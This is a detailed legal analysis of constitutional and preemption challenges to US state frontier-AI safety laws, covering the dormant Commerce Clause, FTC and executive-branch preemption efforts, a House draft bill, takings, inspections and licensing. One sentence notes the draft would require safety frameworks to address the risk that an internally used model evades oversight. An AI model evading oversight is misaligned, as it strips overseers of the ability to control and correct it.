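All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that each of the price cases had been about protectionism. He also pointed out that nearly every state law has effects in other states, so the producers' rule would have threatened many laws that everyone considers valid. However, he left room for challenges to a law that directly regulates transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state.

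The producers' other argument was that Proposition 12 failed Pike balancing, and on this the justices divided four ways.

| Justices | Could a court balance the burden against the benefits here? | Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

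Six justices would have kept balancing for cases like this one, and five thought the burden was substantial. The producers needed a majority to agree with them on both points, but only four justices did. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) also counts six votes for balancing, but it wrongly says the four dissenters would have struck the law down. Chief Justice John Roberts would only have sent the case back for the lower court to do the balancing.

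An AI developer would therefore start with perhaps four sympathetic votes from the Court of 2023 and need a fifth. Sotomayor or Kagan might provide it if the developer showed a much heavier burden than the pork producers did. Barrett looks harder to win over. She objected that nobody can weigh a farmer's costs against a voter's moral concern for pigs, and a judge would have similar trouble weighing a developer's costs against a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic.

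### One model for fifty states

The industry's best argument is that courts should reach a different result for AI than for pork because a developer normally trains a model once and offers the same model everywhere. If one state dictates how to train it, people in the other 49 states get a model built to that state's rules.

Perault and Ramaswamy develop this argument by comparing AI developers' choices with those of the pork producers. A farmer could raise all pigs to California's standard, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there. They argue that an AI developer often has only the first choice. It cannot publish a safety protocol that covers risks in New York alone. It cannot reliably keep its model out of New York either, because users can disguise their location and other companies may build the model into their own products. A developer that publishes its weights cannot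 control where people run them. Many AI products are also free, so the developer has no price to raise when its costs go up.

The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is more closely connected to interstate commerce than pork is, so *Ross* should not settle the matter. Frazier's *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), a paper for the Cato Institute, goes further and claims to find an unnamed principle against state obstruction in more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. Judges seem unlikely to adopt a new doctrine so soon after the Court called for "extreme caution" with the existing one.

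The point about separate versions does distinguish AI from pork, but it helps challengers least against the laws that states have passed. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote before New York amended the RAISE Act, and they worried mainly about start-ups, which the revenue threshold in the frontier safety laws exempts from the heaviest duties. SB 53 also does not look protectionist. California produces hardly any pork, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so the state imposed much of the cost on its own companies.

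The argument has critics with different political views. In Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), Jed Stiglitz of Cornell University says a challenge under the core of the doctrine must show discrimination against other states. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, makes the same point in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) regrets the courts' approach but concedes "a clear trend of judicial reticence".

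Bullock, who works at LawAI, gives the most detailed reply. He notes that in *Pike* the Court specifically said it was not dealing with state safety regulation, which it had long accepted. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the RAISE Act's paperwork will do little for safety, but Bullock considers that a policy judgement on which New York's legislature was entitled to disagree. He expects the frontier safety laws to survive, though his confidence slipped a little as he did more research. He called the commerce argument "legally meritless" in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025) and "legally dubious" a month later.

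*The Evidence Gap*, a later paper from Andreessen Horowitz, says that judges almost never have the data they need for Pike balancing and that the test gives them no method. Nobody knows whether a law's burden is "clearly excessive" when it costs the country two dollars, or three, for every dollar of local benefit. The paper recommends that federal agencies publish cost estimates that courts could use. Until those estimates exist, the gap mostly helps the states, because the challenger has to prove that the burden is excessive.

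### Rulings since *Ross*

Courts have decided too few interstate commerce claims against state internet laws since 2023 to estimate a success rate reliably, and some of the useful rulings involve other industries. Challengers have won when a law reached transactions or users that the state had little basis for regulating.

Minnesota limited price increases for generic drugs that reached patients in the state, even if the manufacturer had sold them to a wholesaler elsewhere. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2023) blocked the law because it probably regulated sales wholly outside Minnesota. The Eighth Circuit agreed in 2025. The rule against extraterritorial state regulation therefore survives in some form, at least in the circuit that would hear a commerce claim against Minnesota's AI laws.

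Internet companies and users have had mixed results with commerce claims against state laws. In November 2023 a federal judge blocked Montana's ban on TikTok, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Montana TikTok Ban Preliminary Injunction Opinion* (2023) also dealt with free speech and federal supremacy, so it is weak evidence for the commerce claim alone. In Utah, residents and a youth group argued that the state's social media law for minors violated the Commerce Clause, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah dismissed that claim in its *Memorandum Decision and Order Granting Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*. Goldman notes in *Court Enjoins the Utah “Minor Protection in Social Media Act”* that the court refused to block the law on commerce grounds before blocking it on free speech grounds.

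The most useful ruling for AI developers came from Utah in September 2026. Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, had blocked visitors from Utah in response to the state's age-check law. The legislature then made websites liable for users who were physically in Utah but used a virtual private network (VPN) to appear elsewhere. Aylo (2026) complained that it would have to change its worldwide operations to comply with the law of a state it had already left.

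Judge David Barlow blocked the new provision, writing that it "essentially imposes strict liability" for working out where users are, according to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*. No technology can locate every user with certainty, so a website could be safe only by checking ages far beyond Utah, as Silverstein (2026) explains in *Federal Court Blocks Utah’s “Actual-Location” Age-Verification Provision*. Barlow thought this burden probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause. The rest of Utah's age-check law stayed in force.

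Barlow's reasoning supports Perault and Ramaswamy's claim that online companies may be unable to leave a state. But the problem was easy to fix, and the sponsor said he might rewrite the bill. A state that required only reasonable efforts to locate users would probably avoid the same result.

### Publishing, training and deployment

The strength of a commerce claim depends heavily on what a state requires a developer to do. The judgements below are estimates because no court has applied the doctrine to these duties.

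Duties to publish a document are the hardest target for a commerce claim, which would very probably fail. People in Texas can read a safety framework that California required, but the requirement doesn't change the model they use. A company can use one document in all three states with frontier safety laws because the required topics are the same, though Perault and Ramaswamy are right that it cannot write such a document for one state alone. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities laws, which also rely on disclosure. States have imposed their own securities rules on out-of-state companies since before the Supreme Court approved the practice in 1917.

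A law that changes how developers train their models is a much better target. Suppose a state barred companies from offering any model whose training data included certain virology papers. A developer would have to remove the papers for everyone or pay for a second training run, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The state would reply that it was setting a condition for products sold within its borders, as Proposition 12 did, and that Proposition 12 also governed how farmers in Iowa raised their pigs. That reply would probably succeed, though less certainly than in the pork case, because a separate model costs so much more than a separate herd.

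The state's position would be much weaker if its rule, like the Minnesota drug law, applied to conduct anywhere, in this case to training a model even if the developer didn't offer it in the state. SB 53 and the Illinois act set no threshold for in-state activity, so a developer with no users in either state could raise this objection. But judges would probably read the laws more narrowly to avoid the problem, and a company with $500 million in revenue is very unlikely to have no users in California or Illinois.

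Developers can also comply with many rules that supposedly govern training without retraining a model. xAI said Colorado's old law would force it to retrain Grok, but a developer can often change a model's behaviour with a filter or different instructions for users in one state. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that the commerce claim is weaker than it was in the 1990s, when a New York judge could treat the internet as something only Congress should regulate, because companies can now tailor online products by state. This argument is weaker for developers that publish their models' weights.

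Limits on deployment inside a state are the safest from these claims, provided that the state does not demand perfect knowledge of users' locations. If Illinois restricts what a chatbot may do for people in Illinois, the developer can switch off the feature there and leave it on in Indiana. Perault and Ramaswamy accept this and want states to regulate harmful local uses, citing a New York proposal on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals.

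### When state laws conflict

The commerce claim would become stronger if states imposed incompatible requirements. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. A driver crossing between them had to stop and change the mudguards. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule even though it was a safety measure that treated local and out-of-state trucks alike. So Bullock's point that courts respect state safety laws has at least one important exception.

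The precedent is old, and the Volokh Conspiracy notes that the Supreme Court has not applied a separate test for inconsistent state regulation in recent decades and that commentators and lower courts doubt whether the test still matters much. But contradictory state rules would also strengthen an ordinary Pike claim. A pork producer could always comply everywhere by following the strictest rule, but a developer facing contradictory rules would not have that option. If it also could not make separate versions of its model or withdraw from a state, it would have no lawful way to offer the model.

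The frontier safety laws are far from conflicting with one another. Their deadlines for reporting safety incidents differ, which creates extra work for developers, but a developer that meets the shortest deadline satisfies them all.

A real conflict between state laws could arise over discrimination. One state might make developers reduce differences in how a model's decisions affect racial groups, as Colorado's first law arguably did, while another prohibited any adjustment for that purpose. State laws could also conflict over AI agents that act for users across many websites. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* warns that states may set different rules for when and how agents must disclose that they are AI. Even then, the developer would have to show that it could not follow each state's rule only where that rule applied.

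A court would also have to decide which state's law should yield. In *Bibb* the choice was fairly easy, because at least 45 states allowed the straight mudguards that Illinois banned. It would be much harder if ten states were on each side. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause* reports that in *Ross* Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested looking to other parts of the Constitution in future cases, including the clause that requires states to respect one another's laws.

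Opponents of regulation could use conflicts between state laws to challenge AI rules without winning in Congress. A state legislature that disliked California's rules could prohibit something California requires, and a developer could then sue California, citing the contradiction. Judges might be suspicious of a conflict that one state created on purpose, but the developer would still have to obey both laws until a court blocked one.

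## Federal preemption by Congress, agencies and the Justice Department

Congress could limit state AI laws by statute, whereas a developer that brings an interstate commerce claim asks judges to infer a limit that Congress never enacted. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so one statute could displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act without any court having to decide whether a safety report is speech. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed such a statute. The Trump administration has instead tried to restrain the states through agencies and lawsuits, with little legal effect so far.

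### Express, field and conflict preemption

In express preemption, Congress specifies in a law which state rules it displaces. Federal cigarette law, for example, bars states from imposing their own requirements "based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. Tobacco companies used that clause to defeat part of Massachusetts's outdoor advertising ban in *Lorillard*.

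Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves no room for state rules, even compatible ones. In *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the federal Natural Gas Act left no room for a Michigan law that required gas companies to get state approval before issuing securities.

Conflict preemption has two forms. In the first, a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law. In the second, called obstacle preemption, it can obey both, but the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts are wary of finding either when Congress has not mentioned state law. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes that courts generally presume against preemption in areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection.

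An executive order alone cannot preempt state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, and Congress makes the laws. An agency's regulations can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to issue them. The Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that without that grant an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" a state's legislation. A president can tell federal officials to sue states, start regulatory proceedings or attach lawful conditions to grants, but California's developers still have to obey SB 53 in the meantime.

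### Airbags, catheters and drug labels

Manufacturers have often argued that federal safety rules override state law, including the negligence law that lets injured people sue. Three Supreme Court cases show when this argument succeeds.

Alexis Geier was hurt when she drove her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree, and she sued Honda for not fitting a driver's airbag. The federal standard for that year required airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of a company's cars. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four, even though under the statute, meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court reasoned that a duty to fit airbags would have obstructed the Transportation Department's plan to introduce a mix of devices gradually.

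*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) involved a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device before it went on sale, and a 1976 statute barred states from setting requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held, eight to one, that this clause also blocked injury suits, since a jury that condemned an approved design would in effect be setting a different requirement. The depth of the FDA's review mattered. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each device of this kind, whereas in 1996 the Court had allowed suits over a pacemaker that reached the market through a review averaging 20 hours.

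The preemption defense failed in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her hand and forearm after an injected anti-nausea drug entered an artery. Wyeth argued that federal law preempted her suit because the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The Court ruled for Levine, six to three, because federal rules let Wyeth strengthen the warning without waiting for permission, so it could have met both its federal and state duties. The Court gave no weight to the FDA's 2006 declaration that its labelling decisions preempted such suits, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position without giving states a chance to comment.

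Makers of generic drugs did better two years later in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). The Court found that they could not change their labels on their own, so it was impossible for them to comply with a state duty to change them. A patient's right to sue could then depend on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic.

In each case that manufacturers won, the state's demand conflicted with a binding federal rule. A federal decision not to regulate is usually not enough to preempt state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a unanimous Court let a suit over a boat engine without a propeller guard proceed, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it. This creates a problem for an administration that wants AI developers to have few duties under either federal or state law. Unless Congress expressly bars the states from acting,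 having fewer federal requirements leaves fewer grounds for preempting state laws.

### From the Senate vote to the White House framework

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, describes the moratorium as a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation, and adds that a later attempt to insert it into a defence bill did even worse.

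President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Besides creating the Justice Department's task force, the order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and declare states with such laws ineligible for certain broadband grants. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that wants Congress to override many state AI laws, had already warned that courts would not let the FCC preempt state laws that don't directly affect communications networks.

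Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only the Justice Department met the order's March deadline, by setting up its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January. As of late June, the Commerce Department had not published its list or its notice about grants, and the FCC could not start until Commerce did.

Under the order, the task force can challenge a state AI law for violating the dormant Commerce Clause, because federal rules already in force override it, or on any other legal ground. Jung, who works for TechFreedom, counts the Justice Department's intervention against Colorado's first AI law as a win, though no judge ruled on the department's claim. As of early December 2026, the task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier safety laws.

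The Justice Department would have trouble finding a good claim against state AI transparency laws such as California's SB 53. No federal regulation specifies what developers must put in a safety framework, so SB 53 has nothing to conflict with. The department can sue a state on its own, as it did over Arizona's immigration law, but in that case it could rely on a large body of federal immigration statutes. A Commerce Clause claim is weak against a duty to publish, and free speech claims belong to the companies. The equal protection theory that the department used against Colorado would not help either, because a duty to report a safety incident does not classify anyone by race or sex.

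In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Jung reads this as a change of strategy from litigation to legislation. The White House also came close to admitting that the executive branch could not override these laws alone.

Several bills followed. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium in 2025, released a draft that would preempt state laws only where they conflicted with its own provisions. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell proposed a bill that would give a federal AI standards centre a permanent legal basis and direct it to help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung expects their bill to let agencies occupy the whole field and so preempt state AI laws by implication. That seems unlikely, because voluntary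 best practices are very different from the comprehensive scheme in *Schneidewind*.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deception theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The executive order directed the agency to explain when that ban preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC issued a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. Its commissioners approved publication by two votes to none (FTC, 2026).

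For example, an employer might pay for a model that ranks job applicants by how well they are likely to perform. In the FTC's view, AI companies have told their customers, explicitly or by implication, that such systems give the most accurate answers they can. If a state then makes the developer liable when the rankings disadvantage a racial group, the developer might adjust them without telling the employer. The FTC would treat this as deception, because the rankings now serve a goal the employer did not ask for. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that obeying state law would be no defence. On this theory, a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts it.

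The FTC does not count ordinary mistakes, such as hallucinations (false statements that models produce because of technical limits), as deliberate steering. A developer can also avoid liability by telling customers about the steering, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

That option undermines the claim of preemption. A developer that tells the employer it adjusts rankings to comply with discrimination law has obeyed the state without deceiving anyone. Moriarty, who advised a former FTC chair appointed by President Biden, thinks the statement tacitly accepts this and relies instead on obstacle preemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson once called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he represented Virginia. The statement claims only that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, which is true of every state law.

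Arnold & Porter suggests a better argument for the FTC, which is that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely because developers may find it hard to disclose every adjustment fully. But the FTC can already sue a developer that hides something important, so it would have to explain why it also needs to preempt the state law.

The FTC's authority is in doubt too. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 colleagues, including those of California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Minnesota, objected that an agency cannot preempt state law through a policy statement. They cited the *Louisiana* decision. The FDA's failed declaration in *Wyeth* also suggests that the FTC could lose, although the FTC, unlike the FDA, invited comments.

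A formal regulation would be stronger. IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?* notes that in the 1980s the FTC banned certain harsh debt collection tactics that some states explicitly allowed, and that the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule because it displaced only state laws that directly conflicted with it. The executive order did not ask for such a rule.

Critics also dispute that customers expect perfect neutrality. Sayyed (2026) argues that slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, boasts that no reasonable customer takes literally. ICLE points to the companies' own warnings, including OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%". But a customer who expects occasional mistakes may still not expect deliberate steering.

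The attorneys general go further and say that correcting a model for bias does not make it less accurate, but that depends on the model. Correcting a hiring tool that underrates women because it learned from a prejudiced manager's decisions makes its rankings more accurate. But if the tool predicts performance well and the groups' results still differ, closing the gap may make it somewhat less accurate.

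The civil liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object on free speech grounds, comparing the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to drop their ideological aims or print a disclaimer. They warn that a later FTC could use the same power over what models say about vaccines or climate science. The R Street Institute shares the administration's dislike of state AI laws, but in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) it fears the proposal would open "a real Pandora's Box". Developers also have reason to worry, because to escape a state discrimination law they would have to let a federal regulator supervise how they tune their models, which they say is protected editorial judgement.

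Even a court that accepted the whole theory would have little reason to apply it to the frontier safety laws. Those laws mainly require developers to publish and report information, which a company can do without changing its models' answers. The FTC's statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

### The Great American AI Act draft

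The most detailed attempt at a federal standard is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June 2026. Its safety duties resemble California's. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, using the same revenue and catastrophic-risk thresholds as the state laws. The framework would have to cover the security of unreleased model weights, the company's response to safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally might evade oversight. Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

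The draft would also require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and set rules for independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The US attorney general could sue developers that broke the main safety duties, and so could state attorneys general in some circumstances.

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They would keep their generally applicable laws, which should include most of the negligence and product liability law used in the chatbot death suits. They could also still regulate how companies deploy, distribute, offer or use AI systems.

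Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013 and "federalize" the three frontier safety laws. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools would probably survive, because it governs what a service offers to users. Most of Colorado's new law would probably survive too, because it mainly covers the use of automated systems in decisions.

The boundary between development and deployment would cause disputes. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model, so California could argue that the duty regulates deployment. Trahan's office evidently disagrees, but judges would interpret the statute's text and give little weight to an explanatory document from one sponsor's office. According to Jung, Anthropic has asked for any preemption to be "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in the states' favour.

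DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the main federal safety duties, like the preemption, would expire after three years. A preempted state law normally stays on the books, so California could then enforce SB 53 again unless it had repealed the law or Congress had extended the preemption. The draft also would not settle the free speech questions, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. A developer could challenge a federal duty to publish risk assessments on the same grounds as a Californian one.

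Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn what is now a minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been sceptical of the strict requirements for companies that Democrats would want in exchange for preemption.

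### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects laws to keep differing from state to state but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

A bare moratorium has become much less likely. It got almost no support on the Senate floor when Republicans controlled the chamber, and many House Democrats oppose even the milder version in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and its co-chair Valerie Foushee denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Democrats who want a national standard will probably push for one that lets states keep stronger laws.

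Trump can veto a bill that leaves states free to regulate AI, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party can pass its preferred version alone. A compromise would probably combine real federal duties with limited or temporary preemption, much like the June draft. Deadlock seems more likely over the next two years and would leave constitutional claims as developers' main route to a national result.

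### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

If Congress acts, a few words in the statute will determine how much state law remains. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling bars them from requiring anything more or different. A bare moratorium stops states from regulating but creates no federal duty.

SB 53's reporting rule shows the difference. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Congress could require a report to a federal agency within 30 days or, under the moratorium, impose no reporting duty at all.

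| Wording of the federal law | California's 15-day duty | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: states may set stricter requirements | Survives | Report to California within 15 days and to the federal agency within 30 |
| Ceiling: no state requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal one | Displaced | Report to the federal agency within 30 days |
| Bare moratorium: no state may enforce a law regulating AI models | Displaced | Nothing |
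| Federal duty with no mention of state law | Probably survives | Report to both, unless a court finds an obstacle |

*Geier* would matter for the last row. A developer can easily meet both deadlines by reporting early, so impossibility preemption would not apply. But if the agency had explained that it chose 30 days to let companies investigate before they reported, a developer could argue that California's shorter deadline defeated that purpose. A sentence in the statute preserving state law would help California, though the similar clause in *Geier* did not save the claim against Honda. The safest wording would specify that a stricter state deadline is not an obstacle to the federal one.

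A federal ceiling can be stricter than the state law it replaces. If Congress copied the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois have chosen, developers would have to report most incidents sooner than SB 53 now requires. But if an incident later showed that 72 hours was too slow, states would have to wait for Congress to shorten the deadline.

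## Claims against audits, licences and federal orders

Like the state laws, the June 2026 House draft relies mainly on publication and reporting. A later Congress could create an agency that inspects models or decides whether companies may release them. Developers would then raise claims about property, searches, censorship and the limits of agency power, which matter less when a company only has to post a document. Courts have barely applied these doctrines to AI, so the outcomes below are estimates. Rulings on federal orders against a single company are firmer, because Anthropic has spent most of 2026 in court with the Pentagon.

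### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and it objected when Congress let the agency publish the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

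The result depended on whether federal law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed it for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so disclosing that data could be a taking. After 1978, companies knew from the law that the agency might disclose their data. Monsanto still submitted more in return for permission to sell its products, so it had no claim over the later data.

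A state could use this reasoning against a developer that releases a model after an audit law takes effect. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned farmers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop, the Court said that selling raisins is not a special government benefit. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. A developer would therefore argue that its chatbot is more like raisins than pesticides. The state would argue the opposite, and its argument seems better for models that might help someone make a weapon.

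*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more useful to developers. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and the state could publish the lists. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled for the companies, though the judges in the majority gave different reasons. The companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and publication would have destroyed the recipes' value as secrets.

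A frontier developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights and training methods. A law that made it publish them would probably be a taking, but one that made it show them to an inspector who kept them confidential probably would not, because the secrets would keep most of their value. Illinois's audits are closer to confidential inspection, since their public reports are redacted. An agency that kept its own copy of the weights would create a risk of theft, which it could reduce by testing models on the developer's computers.

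A developer that proves a taking may still be unable to block the law, because the Supreme Court told Monsanto to seek compensation rather than an injunction. Having to pay compensation would still worry a state, since a court might value a leading developer's methods at billions of dollars. Before winning any award, the developer would have to describe its secrets in detail, which xAI failed to do in its challenge to California's training-data law.

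### Inspections and mandatory audits

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. An inspector normally needs a warrant, or must first let the company take its objections to a neutral decision-maker. *New York v. Burger* (1987) sets out an exception for closely regulated industries. Police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law that allowed such inspections. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, surprise visits were necessary to catch offenders, and the law limited when and what officers could inspect.

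The Court narrowed the exception in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to police on demand, and officers could arrest an owner who refused. The Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because owners had no chance to seek review before they faced a penalty. It had previously recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

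Frontier AI arguably poses such a risk. But courts also consider how long and how heavily governments have regulated a trade, and California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. For now, a court would probably not make AI the fifth industry.

That would restrict a regulator less than it might seem. An agency could still subpoena test results, as long as the developer could ask a judge to review the demand before facing any penalty. The agency could also get a warrant for an unannounced visit to a data centre, perhaps to check the size of a training run, without suspecting a crime. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), it could get the warrant by showing that the visit followed a neutral inspection plan.

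Illinois's audits are harder to classify because the developer hires a private auditor. The Fourth Amendment limits only governments, but in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required them. A developer could make the same argument about its auditor. The developer would probably still lose, because it chooses the auditor, knows the audit is coming and faces a penalty only if the attorney general goes to court. If a judge found the protection inadequate, Illinois could add a procedure for objections and keep the audits.

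### Approval before release

A rule that makes people get official permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and courts presume that such rules are invalid. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have passed, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure was defective. It held that a censor must decide quickly and, to keep a film off the screen, must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The court must then rule promptly.

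The strength of this claim depends on whether releasing a model is speech, which no higher court has decided. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers also need approval, but a new drug isn't considered speech. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, however, treated an export licence for encryption software as a prior restraint.

Suppose Congress bars companies from releasing a frontier model until an agency finds it "safe", but sets no deadline and doesn't define the term. If a court treats the release as speech, it will almost certainly strike down the licence requirement. Congress could make the requirement more likely to survive by giving the agency 60 days, specifying the dangers it may consider and requiring it to sue to block a release. Those changes would also weaken the requirement, because a developer could release the model if the agency ran out of time.

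Courts review licensing rules less strictly when the rules don't depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court let a city require permits for large events in parks without *Freedman*'s full procedure, as long as the standards were clear and applicants could go to court. A licence that depended only on a model's cybersecurity might qualify for this less strict review, but a test of whether the model can explain how to grow a pathogen looks more like review of content.

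The closest precedent for restricting dangerous information is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the order. A regulator could cite the case against a model that gives expert weapons advice, but a developer would reply that a restraint achieves little once another company has released a similar model's weights.

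None of the three frontier safety laws requires developers to get a model approved. New York's ownership statement comes closest, but it doesn't concern how a model behaves.

### Limits on a new federal AI regulator

Several recent Supreme Court decisions on agency power would constrain a federal AI agency. One of them, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), arose from a dispute similar to the one over AI audits. Herring fishermen objected that a federal agency had made them pay up to about $710 a day for observers on their boats, though the statute did not clearly require them to. Lower courts had deferred to the agency under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean.

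If an AI statute required outside evaluations without specifying who pays, courts would therefore give no special deference to the agency's answer. The same would apply to the agency's view of which models the law covers. Congress can avoid the problem by expressly letting the agency define a term such as "frontier model". It probably should, because a fixed computing threshold could soon be out of date.

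The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle for an agency that relies on an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected the agency's plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorised a decision of such economic and political significance. The Federal Trade Commission would almost certainly lose if it used its general power over unfair practices to license AI models. A statute that plainly created a licensing system would pass this test, so the doctrine mainly restricts presidents who want strict AI rules without going through Congress.

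*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits how an agency can impose fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud in its own tribunal. The Court held that he had a right to a jury because the charge resembled a traditional fraud claim. An AI agency that wanted to fine a developer for lying about catastrophic risk would probably have to sue in court. It might be able to fine a developer for a late incident report without going to court, since in 1977 the Court allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules. The House draft avoids most of this problem by having the US attorney general sue.

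Developers could also argue that Congress had given the agency too much legislative power. That argument is weak after *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), in which the Court voted six to three to uphold a programme that charges phone companies to subsidise service in places such as rural areas. The Court upheld it because Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission an "intelligible principle" to follow. No federal statute has failed that test since 1935. An instruction to prevent AI models from causing mass deaths would be at least as specific as many that have passed the test.

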